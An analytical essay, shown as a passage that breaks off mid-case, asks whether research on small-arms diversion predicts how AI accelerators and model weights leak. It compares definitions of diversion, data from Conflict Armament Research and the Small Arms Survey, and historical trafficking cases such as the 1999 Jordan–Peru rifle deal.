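# Do small-arms diversion patterns predict where AI chips and model weights leak from?

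## What counts as diversion, for guns and for AI

In arms control, diversion means that a weapon passes from an authorised holder to an unauthorised one. It is a persistent problem with small arms, which are weapons that one or two people can carry and use, from pistols to portable anti-aircraft missiles. In *Armed Violence within Societies*, a chapter of *Small Arms, Crime and Conflict*, Greene and Marsh (2012) wrote that research had "thoroughly confirmed" that the diversion or misuse of officially authorised transfers matters more than international trafficking that is illegal from start to finish. They added that in most developing or fragile states, weak rules on gun ownership, together with theft, loss and corrupt sale from official holdings, tend to be a bigger worry than guns smuggled across borders.

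Companies and governments now guard the chips that train and run AI models, and the model weights (the files that hold the trained models), somewhat as armies guard rifles. If guns leak mainly through people and institutions that had them lawfully, chips and weights may too, and the places to watch would be approved buyers and staff with access. This inference depends first on what "diversion" includes, and small-arms specialists disagree about that.

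Greene and Marsh made two comparisons. One compares approved international shipments that were diverted with shipments that nobody approved. The other concerns holdings inside a country and counts theft alongside corrupt sale. A theft from a police armoury is therefore evidence for the comparison about holdings but not for the one about transfers. *Preventing diversion of small arms and light weapons*, a report by the British peacebuilding organisation Saferworld, covers both with the phrase "transfers or holdings", and much of the imprecision in the debate comes from switching between the two.

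### Grey and black markets

The usual vocabulary for illegal arms deals comes from the Small Arms Survey, a research project based in Switzerland. *Crime, Conflict, Corruption*, a chapter of its 2001 yearbook, sorts transfers by legality. Legal transfers involve governments, actively or passively, and comply with national and international law. In the grey market, governments, their agents or private individuals exploit loopholes or deliberately get round the law, as when a state secretly arms rebels abroad. Black-market deals clearly break the law and have no official consent, though corrupt officials may take part for their own profit.

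The 2001 chapter concluded that the black market was a small portion of the illicit trade because large illegal shipments could hardly happen without some government awareness. This argument rests on plausibility, and it is shaky because the chapter also counts corrupt officials' private deals as part of the black market, and people in government know about those deals too.

In a 1999 case, Jordan approved the export of 50,000 surplus assault rifles to Peru. Senior Peruvian officials had 10,000 of them dropped by parachute to the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, before Jordan found out and stopped the rest. Under the 2001 scheme, the deal is grey if the officials acted for their government and black if they acted for themselves. The Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception*, a chapter of the 2008 yearbook, treats it as a diversion because Jordan had authorised the export. Greene and Marsh's comparison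 makes sense only if "black market" has the narrow meaning, a trade in which no competent authority approved the transfer. Otherwise the parachuted rifles could count on both sides of the comparison.

### Three definitions

The Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in 2014, obliges its members to prevent diversion but does not define it. *Strengthening Shared Understanding on the Impact of the ATT in Addressing Risks* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes diversion as the rerouting or appropriation of arms, contrary to national or international law, that may change who controls or owns them. UNIDIR saw shortcomings in any definition that rests entirely on state authorisation, since a government can authorise a delivery that breaks an embargo. Most writers on the subject still rely on authorisation, and they draw the boundary in different places.

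*Deadly Deception* uses the narrowest of the common definitions. An arms transfer is diverted when items that a government authorised for export to one end user reach an unauthorised one, or when the authorised end user puts them to unauthorised uses. The definition excludes diversion within a single country and re-export that the original exporter did not restrict. The Small Arms Survey limited it this way because licence reviews, checks on shipments in transit and inspections after delivery can stop an approved export from being diverted, but are of little use against a covert shipment that the exporting government itself arranged.

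Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, dropped the requirement of an export and defined diversion as "the movement from authorized to unauthorized possession or use", during a transfer or after it. He also addressed whose authorisation counts, which shorter definitions leave open. In his account, a diversion can occur if even one of the states involved in a transfer has withheld its permission.

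Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones and traces them back to their source, uses an even broader definition. Its *Typology of Diversion* (2018) covers any loss of weapons from state control that ends with unauthorised users acquiring them. This includes capture in battle, looting after a state collapses, and direct supply, in which a state backs a delivery from the factory to an unauthorised group. The Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) excludes cases where a government deliberately arms an illicit recipient, because its definition requires that a state lose control. The two organisations could therefore agree on the facts of a shipment but disagree on whether it was diverted.

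For international sales, the permission is recorded in an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an official document in which the importing state identifies the state body that will finally receive the weapons. A private buyer signs an end-user statement, which serves a similar purpose but carries less authority. Either document may include a promise about retransfer, which means passing imported goods on to another recipient. The promise can range from a duty to notify the exporting state to an absolute ban on re-export.

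The certificate's reliability depends on how well officials check it. The Small Arms Survey reported that a trafficker could buy a blank one from a corrupt official for as little as $200. A Polish licensing officer approved a sale on a certificate in the name of the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen two years after that country had ceased to exist, and the weapons went to Croatia. Such a shipment counts as authorised only because an official signed for it, and the finding about authorised transfers includes many like it.

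### Chips, weights and who gives permission

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Manufacturers mount several accelerators in a server, and operators fill data centres with servers. In terms of diversion, an accelerator is fairly similar to a rifle, because it is a physical object made in a factory and a person who hands it over no longer has it.

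Model weights are less like a rifle, because they are stored in files that can be copied. The weights are a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and one training run can leave many of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, usually to give an existing model a new skill or manner, and it also produces checkpoints. Some fine-tuning produces only an adapter, a small file of added weights that is useless without the base model. Copying any of these files leaves the original in place, so the owner may find nothing missing.

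Under US export controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send chips above set performance thresholds, and servers that contain them, to China and certain other countries. Companies also need a licence to re-export restricted servers from a third country, or to sell them to a customer that has its headquarters in China but its data centre elsewhere. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications to send China some chips roughly in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026).

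Model weights have had no comparable regime. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable unpublished models, but in May the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In most cases, the company that trained a model decides who may hold its weights, through employment contracts, access rights and licence terms. "Authorised" therefore means something different for weights than for rifles or servers, and definitions based on state permission fit weights badly.

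### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to four events. In the second event, a company outside China lawfully buys a server containing restricted accelerators, then ships it to a Chinese customer without the required US licence.

| Event | Small Arms Survey, transfer definition | Marsh | Conflict Armament Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels capture a rifle from an army | Only if the army had imported it | Yes | Yes |
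| A buyer reships an AI server | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a broad reading of "state control" |
| An employee copies model weights | No | Yes, if copying is movement | Only by analogy |
| An outside intruder steals model weights | No | Yes, if copying is movement | Only by analogy |

Whether the rifle counts as diverted depends on where the army got it. *Deadly Deception* dates a diversion to the moment when physical control passes from the authorised party to an unauthorised one, which can be years after delivery, so an imported rifle counts. A rifle from the country's own factory does not, because it was never transferred internationally.

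The server is the easiest of the four to classify. US rules restrict re-export, which satisfies the Small Arms Survey's condition. They also satisfy Marsh's, even if the country where the server stood did not object to the sale. The server fits Conflict Armament Research's wording too, although it belonged to a private company and was never in a state's hands, provided that "state control" includes private ownership under state regulation. It has to, because the organisation counts leakage from civilian stockpiles as well as national ones.

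The definitions fit model weights less well. Nobody authorised an export, so the Small Arms Survey's definition excludes both events. Marsh's definition covers both if making a copy counts as movement. Conflict Armament Research's covers them only if the developer's control is treated as equivalent to the state's, and even then "loss" is an odd word for something the developer still has.

The two rows on weights have identical entries because none of the three definitions separates the employee from the intruder. That distinction is the most useful one for anyone deciding how to protect a model, since background checks and limits on access are aimed at the employee and network defences at the intruder.

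### A prediction that can fail

A wide enough definition of diversion also makes the small-arms prediction almost impossible to disprove. Suppose diversion means any loss from lawful control, and the prediction is that AI chips and weights will leak mainly by diversion. Leading accelerators come from a few companies, which sell them first to customers who may lawfully have them. The weights of the most capable models begin on computers that their developers own or rent. A theft by a hijacker, a dishonest distributor, a hacker or a bribed guard would therefore confirm the prediction. Only an item made without permission in the first place could count against it. Home-made guns exist in quantity, so the prediction could be wrong for guns, but nobody makes leading accelerators in secret workshops.

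The remedy is to ask two questions about each leak: whose holdings did the item come from, and did the person who took it out have permission to have it or use it? There is a precedent in the Small Arms Survey's *Arsenals Adrift*, another chapter of the 2008 yearbook. It defines diversion broadly, as unauthorised transfer from the stocks of lawful users to the illicit market, but then lists theft by members of the armed forces apart from theft by outsiders who break in or attack. Carried over to AI, the two questions give three classes:

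- Misuse by an authorised holder: someone with permission passes the item on or uses it outside the permission. The buyer who reships a server belongs here, as does the employee who copies weights that the job gave access to.
- Theft from an authorised holder: someone without permission takes the item from a party that had it lawfully. The captured rifle and the intruder's copy of the weights belong here.
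- Unauthorised production: someone makes the item outside any permission, as with a home-made gun.

M, T and U are the numbers of items that leak in each of these ways. The wide prediction is that M + T is greater than U. The narrower prediction, that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take, is that M is greater than T. In an invented record of 100 leaks, M is 5, T is 90 and U is 5. The wide prediction holds, by 95 to 5, but the narrower one fails, by 5 to 90. A developer that had relied on the narrower prediction would have spent its money watching staff while outsiders took most of what leaked.

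Each item counts once, at the point where it first leaves authorised hands. This matters because guns last for decades. Conflict Armament Research found recently diverted weapons that dated from the 1940s, and a rifle may be sold illegally many times after it is stolen. Those later sales are black-market trade in the everyday sense, but not a separate source of supply. If an insider knowingly helps an outsider, the leak counts as misuse because it needed someone with permission.

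Front companies are harder to classify. A firm that buys servers in its own name but lies about how it will use them counts here as an authorised holder, because the seller and the state allowed it to have them. This choice favours the small-arms prediction. A reader who considers the lie a kind of theft would move every such case from M to T.

Deliberate supply falls outside all three classes unless it breaks a condition that binds the supplier. A state that passes on imported rifles in breach of its end-user certificate has misused them, but a state that gives away rifles it made itself, where no embargo or other law forbids it, has made a policy choice, however harmful. The same goes for a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

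## How strong the small-arms finding is

Armies, police forces and licensed dealers buy almost all factory-made guns when they are new, so we would expect most illegal guns to have begun in lawful hands. It is much harder to establish how they left lawful hands and who took them. Nobody has a representative count of illegal guns by source, so researchers rely on collections of cases, a few local studies and a large set of records from war zones.

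### Early estimates

*The Legal-Illicit Link*, a chapter of the Small Arms Survey's 2002 yearbook, concluded that small arms become illicit mainly through the diversion of legal stockpiles, and that government patronage is the leading source of weapons for most rebels and other non-state armed groups. Its evidence on patronage consists of cases, such as Libya's shipments to the Irish Republican Army and South Africa's support for the Renamo rebels in Mozambique. In the Middle East, it counted six governments that had supported more than 19 armed groups over ten years, although the governments denied many of the transfers. These cases show that patronage is common, but showing that it is the leading source would require comparing the number of weapons that groups received from patrons with the numbers they captured, bought or made.

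The two conclusions are consistent only under a wide definition of diversion. In 2002 the Small Arms Survey listed government supply to armed groups as one of six methods of diversion, along with others such as small-scale smuggling and battlefield seizure. Its *Who's Buying?* (2008) uses a narrower definition that excludes deliberate supply. Combining the 2002 conclusion with the 2008 definition therefore leaves out the source that the Survey once ranked first.

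The 2002 chapter values the legal trade at about $4 billion a year and the illicit trade at probably no more than $1 billion. These figures do not settle the matter either, because they measure only annual trade and so exclude guns that burglars steal from homes and keep.

*Arsenals Adrift*, the Small Arms Survey's 2008 chapter on stockpiles, attributes about 40 per cent of the illicit ammunition in northern Kenya to leaks from Kenyan forces. James Bevan, a researcher for the organisation, had traced ammunition there between 2006 and 2008. The estimate covers only the 7.62 x 39 mm cartridge, which Kalashnikov-type rifles fire, but the chapter's opening lines omit this limit. The main source was a local auxiliary force, the Kenya Police Reserves, which had a record of "losing" ammunition. Paramilitaries in the region often dealt with members of their own clan, and a cartridge sold for about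 $3. This is misuse by authorised holders, in very small amounts that add up. But the estimate leaves about 60 per cent of the cartridges unexplained, and some of those may have leaked from other countries' forces.

The other figure is for civilian owners, who lose about 1 in 1,000 of their guns to theft each year. The Small Arms Survey had theft data from ten countries, including Australia, the Philippines, Sweden and the United States. It applied the rate to the world's roughly 650 million civilian guns, which gives 650,000 stolen guns a year. Most of the ten are rich countries with good police records, so the 650,000 is a rough guess. Even a low rate matters because guns last so long. At this rate, a gun kept in a home for 30 years has about a 3 per cent chance of being stolen.

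Outsiders seem to take most of the guns that leak from civilians. The Small Arms Survey judged that home burglary was the main route, even allowing for straw purchasing, in which an eligible person buys a gun for someone who is not legally allowed to own one. In Australia, more than 70 per cent of the firearms stolen between February and July 2004 came from private homes. Around 60 per cent of the guns stolen from homes had been in safes or other locked containers that met the legal standard.

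Losses from official holdings show no such regular pattern, because insiders took the weapons in some cases and outsiders in others. In Papua New Guinea, a 2004 audit estimated that about 30 per cent of police small arms had gone to the illicit market, and the Small Arms Survey treated the loss as theft by insiders. In Ukraine, about $32 billion of the country's $89 billion in military stocks disappeared between 1992 and 1998, largely because of senior officials with unchecked control over them, though that total includes much more than small arms. In the Solomon Islands, fighters captured from the police almost all the factory-made weapons that intensified the conflict of 1998 to 2003. In northern Uganda, members of a sub-clan overran an army barracks in 1979 and took an estimated 60,000 assault rifles.

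### The largest set of cases

Conflict Armament Research gave a fuller breakdown in its 2018 *Typology of Diversion*. Its investigators had by then documented 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries affected by conflict. They could identify the point of diversion in only 1,072 cases, or 9.7 per cent. A case may be a single rifle or a large batch of cartridges, and the 1,072 cases contain 735 weapons and 206,198 rounds of ammunition.

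| How the items got out | Cases | Weapons | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield capture | 321 (30%) | 183 (25%) | 3,600 (2%) |
| Loss from national custody, means undetermined | 291 (27%) | 233 (32%) | 747 (under 1%) |
| State-sponsored diversion | 236 (22%) | 115 (16%) | 119,406 (58%) |
| Poor stockpile security | 124 (12%) | 125 (17%) | 0 |
| State collapse | 57 (5%) | 43 (6%) | 2,186 (1%) |
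| Unclear | 43 (4%) | 36 (5%) | 80,259 (39%) |
| Total | 1,072 | 735 | 206,198 |

For the unclear cases, the numbers of weapons and rounds are what remains after subtraction of the other rows from the totals.

The leading diversion route is battlefield capture when measured by cases, undetermined loss when measured by weapons, and state sponsorship when measured by ammunition. A government that wants to know how often its controls fail would look at cases, while one that worries about how long a rebel group can keep fighting might care more about ammunition. Quoting only one measure can make any of the three routes look like the main one.

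The 58 per cent share of ammunition attributed to state-backed deliveries is probably too high. These deliveries are easier to document because they arrive in large quantities. Conflict Armament Research also recorded no ammunition under poor stockpile security, because states usually log cartridges in bulk and cannot verify small losses. The Kenyan evidence suggests that such losses can be large in total.

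### Who took the weapons

The narrower prediction from small arms is that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T). Testing it requires a person or institution that took the item in each case, and about half of the cases have none.

Battlefield capture is theft from an authorised holder, which puts 321 cases in T. State-sponsored diversion is the nearest thing to M, but it covers three practices:

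- In 44 cases, a state backed a delivery to unauthorised users directly from the country of manufacture.
- In 150 cases, a state passed on imported items, and Conflict Armament Research could not tell whether it had promised the manufacturing country not to. In nearly all of them the manufacturer had not replied to a request for information.
- In 42 cases, a state passed on imported items in apparent breach of an end-user certificate.

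Deliberate supply counts as misuse only if it breaks a condition that binds the supplier. The 42 apparent breaches qualify, and some of the other 194 cases may too, if they broke an embargo or an agreement that investigators did not see.

The remaining 515 cases could belong to either class. Poor stockpile security, for example, covers both a storekeeper who sells a rifle and an intruder who enters through an unlocked door. When a state collapses, soldiers may leave with their weapons or looters may empty the depot.

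Suppose, generously to the prediction, that all 236 state-sponsored cases count as misuse. Let x be the number of the 515 unassigned cases that were also misuse. M is then greater than T only if

236 + x > 321 + (515 − x).

This requires x to be at least 301, so misuse would have to explain 58 per cent of the unassigned cases. If only the 42 apparent breaches count and the other 194 drop out, the requirement rises to 398 cases, or 77 per cent. Either share is possible, since insiders may well be behind many losses from badly run stores. For 113 of the undetermined losses, however, Conflict Armament Research thought capture or poor security more plausible than one kind of misuse, unauthorised retransfer by the state. That leaves open whether insiders sold the weapons.

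Counting weapons gives almost the same answer as counting cases, with captures outnumbering state-sponsored diversions in both. Counting ammunition gives the opposite answer if the state-sponsored deliveries broke a binding condition and so count as misuse. In that case, authorised parties let out at least 119,406 rounds (M), while outsiders took at most 86,792 (T), which is every other round in the dataset.

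These data are consistent with the view that illegal weapons come from official holdings, but they cannot be used to test it. Conflict Armament Research counted only losses from state control, so the 1,072 cases could not have included a home-made gun, and the wide prediction, M + T > U, could not have failed.

### Problems with the sample

Conflict Armament Research warned that its data are not representative of diversion risk in any region or country. Its investigators go where security conditions and national authorities allow. They documented 950 of the 1,072 cases in East Africa and the Middle East and only 13 in South-east Asia. None came from the Americas, where gun violence has more to do with crime than with war.

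The nine-tenths of cases without a known point of diversion probably differ from the rest. Investigators lose the trail when an item is so old that the records have gone, has no useful marks, or passed through governments and companies that keep poor records or do not reply. These problems are less common with recent weapons from armies that mark their rifles. In 178 of the undetermined losses, the evidence that a state had held the item was an import or arsenal mark, which investigators would not have for an unmarked rifle. The traced cases therefore probably overstate the share of weapons that came from well-documented official stocks, which is the share the small-arms finding concerns.

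Another weakness is that the dataset, a sample of items that investigators happened to examine, does not reflect how one state collapse can release more guns than years of theft and corrupt sale. State collapse accounts for just 43 weapons in the dataset. The Small Arms Survey reports that looters took half a million weapons from Albanian military depots in 1997. It also estimates that more than four million small arms passed from Iraqi state security forces' stocks into Iraqi society after the 2003 invasion, though it notes that this was technically not diversion, because Iraqi law did not forbid people to own military weapons.

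### Newer evidence from the Sahel

Work published since 2018 attributes more diversion to capture by outsiders, at least in West Africa. Conflict Armament Research's *Point-Blank* (2025) covers weapons that security forces recovered from Salafi jihadist groups in the central Sahel (Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger) between 2015 and 2023. At least one-fifth had come from the custody of eight states. ADF's *Report Weapons Looted from Militaries Fuel Sahel Jihadist Violence* (2025), an article in a US military magazine, lists the states as Burkina Faso, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia, Libya, Mali, Niger and Nigeria.

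allAfrica's *Where Do Jihadist Groups in the Sahel Get Their Weapons?* reports a sample of more than 700 weapons and describes the looting of armies as the groups' main source. The finding that at least one-fifth were looted is too weak to support that claim, because one-fifth is about 140 weapons, which leaves up to 560 without a known origin. The evidence is better for newer weapons, which the groups obtained "mainly, if not exclusively" by attacking Sahelian forces, but weapons made and exported to the region after 2011 were only 7 per cent of the sample, according to ADF.

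Most of the rest were assault rifles several decades old, and the groups commonly bought such weapons on illicit markets. We can learn little about the original leak from the market purchase, because the leak may have happened in another country decades earlier. *TOCTA Sahel firearms 2023* (2023), an assessment from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, mentions rifles that Tuareg rebels kept after their 1990 uprisings, some in hidden caches. Other old rifles could have left official custody recently, because several armies in the region still use weapons of that age. According to ReliefWeb's *Point-Blank*, an opinion article about the study, the researchers think one-fifth is almost certainly an underestimate.

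Studies of neighbouring areas give similar figures. Inkstick's *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* reports that 17 per cent of the weapons investigators examined from Boko Haram-linked insurgents in south-eastern Niger came from the stockpiles of Chad, Niger and Nigeria. More than one-fifth of the ammunition came from Nigerian custody alone. Reuters reported that the researchers did not suggest that any government was sending the militants weapons. Conflict Armament Research also found no evidence that jihadist groups in the central Sahel could get weapons directly from outside the region.

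Patronage, the leading source in the 2002 account, is thus hard to find in this part of Africa, but it persists elsewhere. Conflict Armament Research has documented more than 800 missile and drone components from ships intercepted in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and reported a continuing supply of Iranian-origin equipment to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. These are not small arms, but they show the kind of state-linked supply route that the Sahel study did not find. The balance between M and T differs from one war to the next, so a global average would mean little even if someone could calculate it.

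### Large transfers and small leaks

Ukraine has imported large quantities of Western weapons since Russia's invasion in 2022, so it is a useful test of how widely the finding applies. A joint study by the Small Arms Survey and the Ukrainian Center for Security Studies found little evidence that a large percentage of these weapons were reaching criminals or armed groups, according to AFP's *'No proof' of mass diversion of Ukraine arms to criminals* (2025). However, Ukrainian authorities had seized substantially more illegally held weapons since the invasion began. The Small Arms Survey warned in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that loss, abandonment and informal stockpiling create the conditions for later diversion. Because weapons last for decades, a few years with little known diversion are weak evidence that they will stay secure.

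The Ukrainian case is consistent with the small-arms finding, which concerns where illegal guns come from rather than what share of legal guns leak. The estimate for civilian owners is that one gun in 1,000 leaks each year, which adds up to 650,000 guns worldwide. Most illegal weapons could therefore have begun as authorised ones even if nearly every authorised transfer went as planned.

### Seizure and tracing records

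Records of police and customs seizures are thin, though they ought to give a broader picture than fieldwork in war zones. In *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (2026), written for UNIDIR, Giezendanner, Guedes Gonçalves Costa and colleagues reviewed what governments report to the United Nations and found no single global dataset on illicit flows. Separate UN bodies ask states for similar information but don't combine it.

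Government reporting on diversion is especially sparse. Between 2014 and 2024, 153 states reported on how they were carrying out the UN Programme of Action on small arms, a 2001 agreement. Of these, 47 said they collected information on domestic incidents of diversion connected with international transfers, 25 said how many incidents there were, and only four provided more detail. Some states do not collect the information systematically, and others consider it too sensitive to publish.

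The best seizure figures come from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. According to Giezendanner and colleagues, its 2020 global study counted at least 550,000 firearms seized in 2016 and 2017. National figures ranged from 10 to 300,000 guns a year, so one country's figure for a single year equals more than half the two-year total. A separate UN analysis of data from 14 states found that authorities had established the illicit origin or context in only 28 per cent of cases. Even if all the guns in those cases had come from lawful holdings, the origin of nearly three-quarters would still be unknown.

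Seizures are also a poor measure of how many illegal guns there are. A rise in seizures may mean more trafficking, better policing or more complete reporting, and Giezendanner and colleagues noted that the official UN indicator cannot separate these explanations. Estimates made around 2000 put the illicit trade at 10 to 50 per cent of the value of the whole small-arms trade. Few researchers have been willing to offer a new estimate, because the value of the legal trade is also unknown.

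Greene and Marsh's phrase "thoroughly confirmed" is therefore too strong if it implies that someone has measured the ratio of diverted transfers to wholly illegal ones. Their conclusion is better understood as a judgement by specialists who have seen many cases. Investigators keep finding formerly authorised weapons in illegal hands, which supports that judgement but doesn't establish the ratio.

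### Guns from workshops

Home-made guns are exceptions to the finding. They range from crude weapons made by blacksmiths to guns with 3D-printed parts. Some armed groups manufacture weapons on a larger scale. Conflict Armament Research has studied launchers that Islamic State built for urban fighting and landmines that the Houthis produced in Yemen.

Even these producers depend partly on lawful trade. An 18-month investigation by Conflict Armament Research found that Islamic State's buyers used front companies and proxy purchasers to get goods for its weapons programme. The Houthis could make some drone components but bought the more sophisticated electronics from foreign suppliers. Giezendanner and colleagues suggested that controls may need to focus more on parts and technical knowledge, which can spread without any weapon crossing a border. If so, a finding about where complete guns come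 from will gradually cover less of the problem.

Converted blank-firing guns, a recurring problem for European police, are harder to classify. They start as alarm or starting pistols that cannot fire bullets, which adults in some countries can buy with few formalities. Someone then alters the barrel so that the pistol fires live ammunition. The gun looks diverted because the sale was lawful. But the buyer had no permission to own a firearm, and the pistol became one only when it was converted. On that reasoning, it belongs with unauthorised production. If a dealer sells a gun built to fire bullets to a licensed owner who later passes it on, that gun belongs with misuse.

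### Guns from smugglers

Smuggling is often only the later part of a diversion, which makes it a weaker counter-example than it looks. In northern Nigeria, Conflict Armament Research studied weapons used in conflicts between herders and farmers. Some had leaked from state stockpiles across the Sahel before long-range criminal networks carried them into the country.

The G3 rifles now common on illicit markets in Somalia probably have a similar history. Conflict Armament Research concluded in 2025, from a decade of data, that independent gunsmiths in Yemen had almost certainly modified many of them before traffickers took them to Somalia. The G3 is a factory-made military rifle, so the gunsmiths altered existing weapons, which had presumably left some official stock earlier. As is common with old weapons, the smuggling route is better documented than the original leak.

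Trafficking still affects who can get a gun and at what price. *Arms trafficking routes into northern Mali have been disrupted*, by the organised-crime research network GI-TOC, reports that prices for illicit arms rose significantly as established routes became less viable. New routes then began to emerge, including one from northern Nigeria. So a government may have good reason to police smuggling even where nearly every smuggled gun was once legal.

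Guns from US shops are the most difficult case for the finding. People buy guns legally in the United States, and smugglers carry them over the border a few at a time, a flow Mexican officials call the "ant trade". In 2001, Mexican officials estimated that 80 per cent of the country's illegal weapons came from the United States, according to the Small Arms Survey. By 2007, Mexico's National Defence Commission put the share at 99 per cent of the weapons confiscated from criminals. Both estimates are old, they measure different things, and neither shows how the guns left American owners.

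The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms examined 1,530 of its trafficking investigations from July 1996 to December 1998. Straw purchasers appeared in 46.3 per cent of them, and 11.1 per cent involved shipments across international borders. These percentages cover only cases that agents chose to pursue, so they may not hold for trafficking in general.

The mixture of sources is even less certain in Haiti, where no published breakdown gives the share of each. Giezendanner and colleagues gave an estimate of 270,000 to 500,000 small arms in the country. They described illicit guns in Latin America and the Caribbean as diverted from legal sources, including commercial ones, and then trafficked to gangs. Haiti also has a domestic source, because its governments armed friendly civilian groups in the 1990s. The Small Arms Survey noted that many of these militias later turned to crime and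 political violence.

The border trade supports Greene and Marsh's finding about lawful holdings but counts against their finding about authorised transfers. Each gun began in a licensed shop and often left it with a buyer who was allowed to own it. But no government authorised these guns for export, so in a comparison of international transfers they count as black-market trafficking once they cross the border. Where they dominate, as they seem to in Mexico, the finding about authorised transfers is wrong. An export-control office that inspected only licensed shipments would miss these guns.

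## How weapons pass out of authorised hands, and what that predicts

A weapon sold abroad passes through brokers, carriers and customs officers on its way to the buyer, and any of them may be able to send it somewhere else. The Small Arms Survey sorts diverted exports by the point at which an unauthorised party takes physical control: in the country of origin, in transit, at delivery or after delivery. The planning often starts much earlier. A diversion at sea, for example, may depend on papers prepared before the ship left port.

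### Four stages at which custody breaks

The table gives one case for each stage, all from the Small Arms Survey's 2008 chapter on diverted transfers.

| Stage | Case | Who acted | Document abused | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | Chinese rifles and rockets to the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan rebel group, 2003–04 | Middlemen working for the rebels | North Korean papers, possibly forged | An escort or satellite tracking |
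| In transit | 3,000 Nicaraguan rifles to Colombian paramilitaries, 2001 | Two arms brokers and a ship's captain | Forged order and end-user certificate for Panama's police | A telephone call to the Panamanian police |
| At delivery | Five million Ukrainian cartridges to Liberia, 2000 | The government of Côte d'Ivoire, with arms traffickers | Genuine end-user certificate signed by the head of state | Comparing the order with the army's rifles, or a credible threat of inspection |
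| After delivery | US rifle parts made into illegal rifles in Europe, 1999–2007 | A European company | Licence applications for small batches of parts | Adding up the orders |

Forged papers are the easiest deception to catch, provided that someone checks them. Investigators from the Organization of American States concluded that one telephone call could have prevented the Nicaraguan diversion. More elaborate schemes use two sets of documents. In 2002 traffickers flew about 200 tons of old Yugoslav weapons to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. The cargo manifests listed Nigeria as the destination, while requests to fly the same aircraft to Liberia described the load as "mining drilling equipment", according to UN News (2002). Each set looked plausible on its own, and only someone who had both would have noticed the contradiction.

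Diversion is harder to prevent when the papers are genuine than when they are forged. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) reports that Ukraine said it had authenticated the Ivorian certificate and sent a representative with the cargo. The Ivorian military took delivery and then loaded most of the cartridges onto a plane for Liberia. None of the four rifle types listed in the Ivorian army's inventory could fire that cartridge, which was a warning sign before the sale. Human Rights Watch argued that exporting governments in the region had little interest in noticing such signs, because asking fewer questions made a sale more likely.

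Checks also cost more after a weapon has left the exporting country. In 2007 the US State Department spent an average of $330 on each small-arms licence it reviewed. Yearly inspections of exported Stinger anti-aircraft missiles took from 6 hours of staff time and $2,600 in travel in one US military command to 1,916 hours and $71,000 in another.

Controls are therefore weakest at the stage when diversion appears to happen most often. Holtom and Jongleux (2019), in a Small Arms Survey paper also called *Preventing Diversion*, place that stage after weapons arrive in the importing country. Yet when members of the Arms Trade Treaty listed possible countermeasures in 2018, the longest part of the list dealt with the stage before shipment. Major exporters, which control that earlier stage, had contributed much of the list.

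### Jordan to Peru, 1999

Sarkis Soghanalian, who brokered the sale that armed the FARC, said it began in Paris in 1998. Much of the detail comes from his interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Dealer Implicates Peru Spy Chief in Smuggling Ring* (2000). He had good reason to present himself as a dupe, but Peruvian court testimony and American and Jordanian accounts support central parts of his story.

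The Peruvian buyers, among them a retired army lieutenant, agreed to buy 50,000 surplus East German rifles at $95 each. They supplied letters of credit, papers identifying them as army representatives, and end-user certificates that named their government as the buyer. Jordanian officials consulted American officials, who saw no sign of anything illegal and did not object.

The first plane, carrying 4,000 rifles, was delayed in Spain, missed its permitted landing time in Peru and returned to Jordan. When Soghanalian visited Lima in January 1999, his hosts flew him over a jungle drop zone and told him that parachutes were the only way to supply the troops there. They also begged him to accept cash, but he says he refused because taking it would have alarmed the US authorities.

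Senior officials in Lima then found a Ukrainian-registered cargo plane with help from a Russian military attaché. Rollers fitted to its floor let pallets slide out through the tail door in flight. The plane flew from Amman through the Canary Islands, Mauritania and Grenada, dropped its load over Colombia and landed at Iquitos in Peru. It made at least four such drops between March and August.

Colombian forces seized some of the rifles after the first drop and, with American help, traced them to the Jordanian sale. Jordan cancelled the contract, and the other 40,000 rifles stayed where they were. The Small Arms Survey noted that the tracing might have come too late to stop the smugglers if they had scratched off the serial numbers.

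Authenticating the certificates would not have helped, because they were apparently real. Jordan could probably have stopped or delayed the scheme by sending an official to travel with the rifles until Peru's army signed for them, which would have cost little more than a return air ticket. A visit to Peru soon after the first supposed delivery would almost certainly have exposed the scheme.

In 2006, Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief at the time of the deal, was sentenced to 20 years in prison for it. Some observers had at first suspected rogue army officers instead. Either way, the case is misuse by an authorised holder, because officials of the approved buyer sent the rifles elsewhere.

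### Uganda to Liberia, 2000

In the second case, the authorised holder did not know it was losing its weapons. A UN panel investigated, and its report accompanies the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 October 2001 from the Chairman* (2001).

Uganda's army bought sub-machine guns from Slovakia through an Egyptian broker, Sharif al-Masri. The guns did not meet the contract's specifications, so the army asked him to return them to the manufacturer. Instead, he sold them to Pecos, a company in Guinea. Human Rights Watch described Pecos as a front that supplied forged Guinean end-user certificates to the network of the arms dealer Viktor Bout. The Slovak Spectator (2001) reported that another dealer told the UN panel that Peter Jusko, whom the panel named alongside Pecos, could provide certificates within 24 hours for $50,000. Jusko denied any knowledge of their use.

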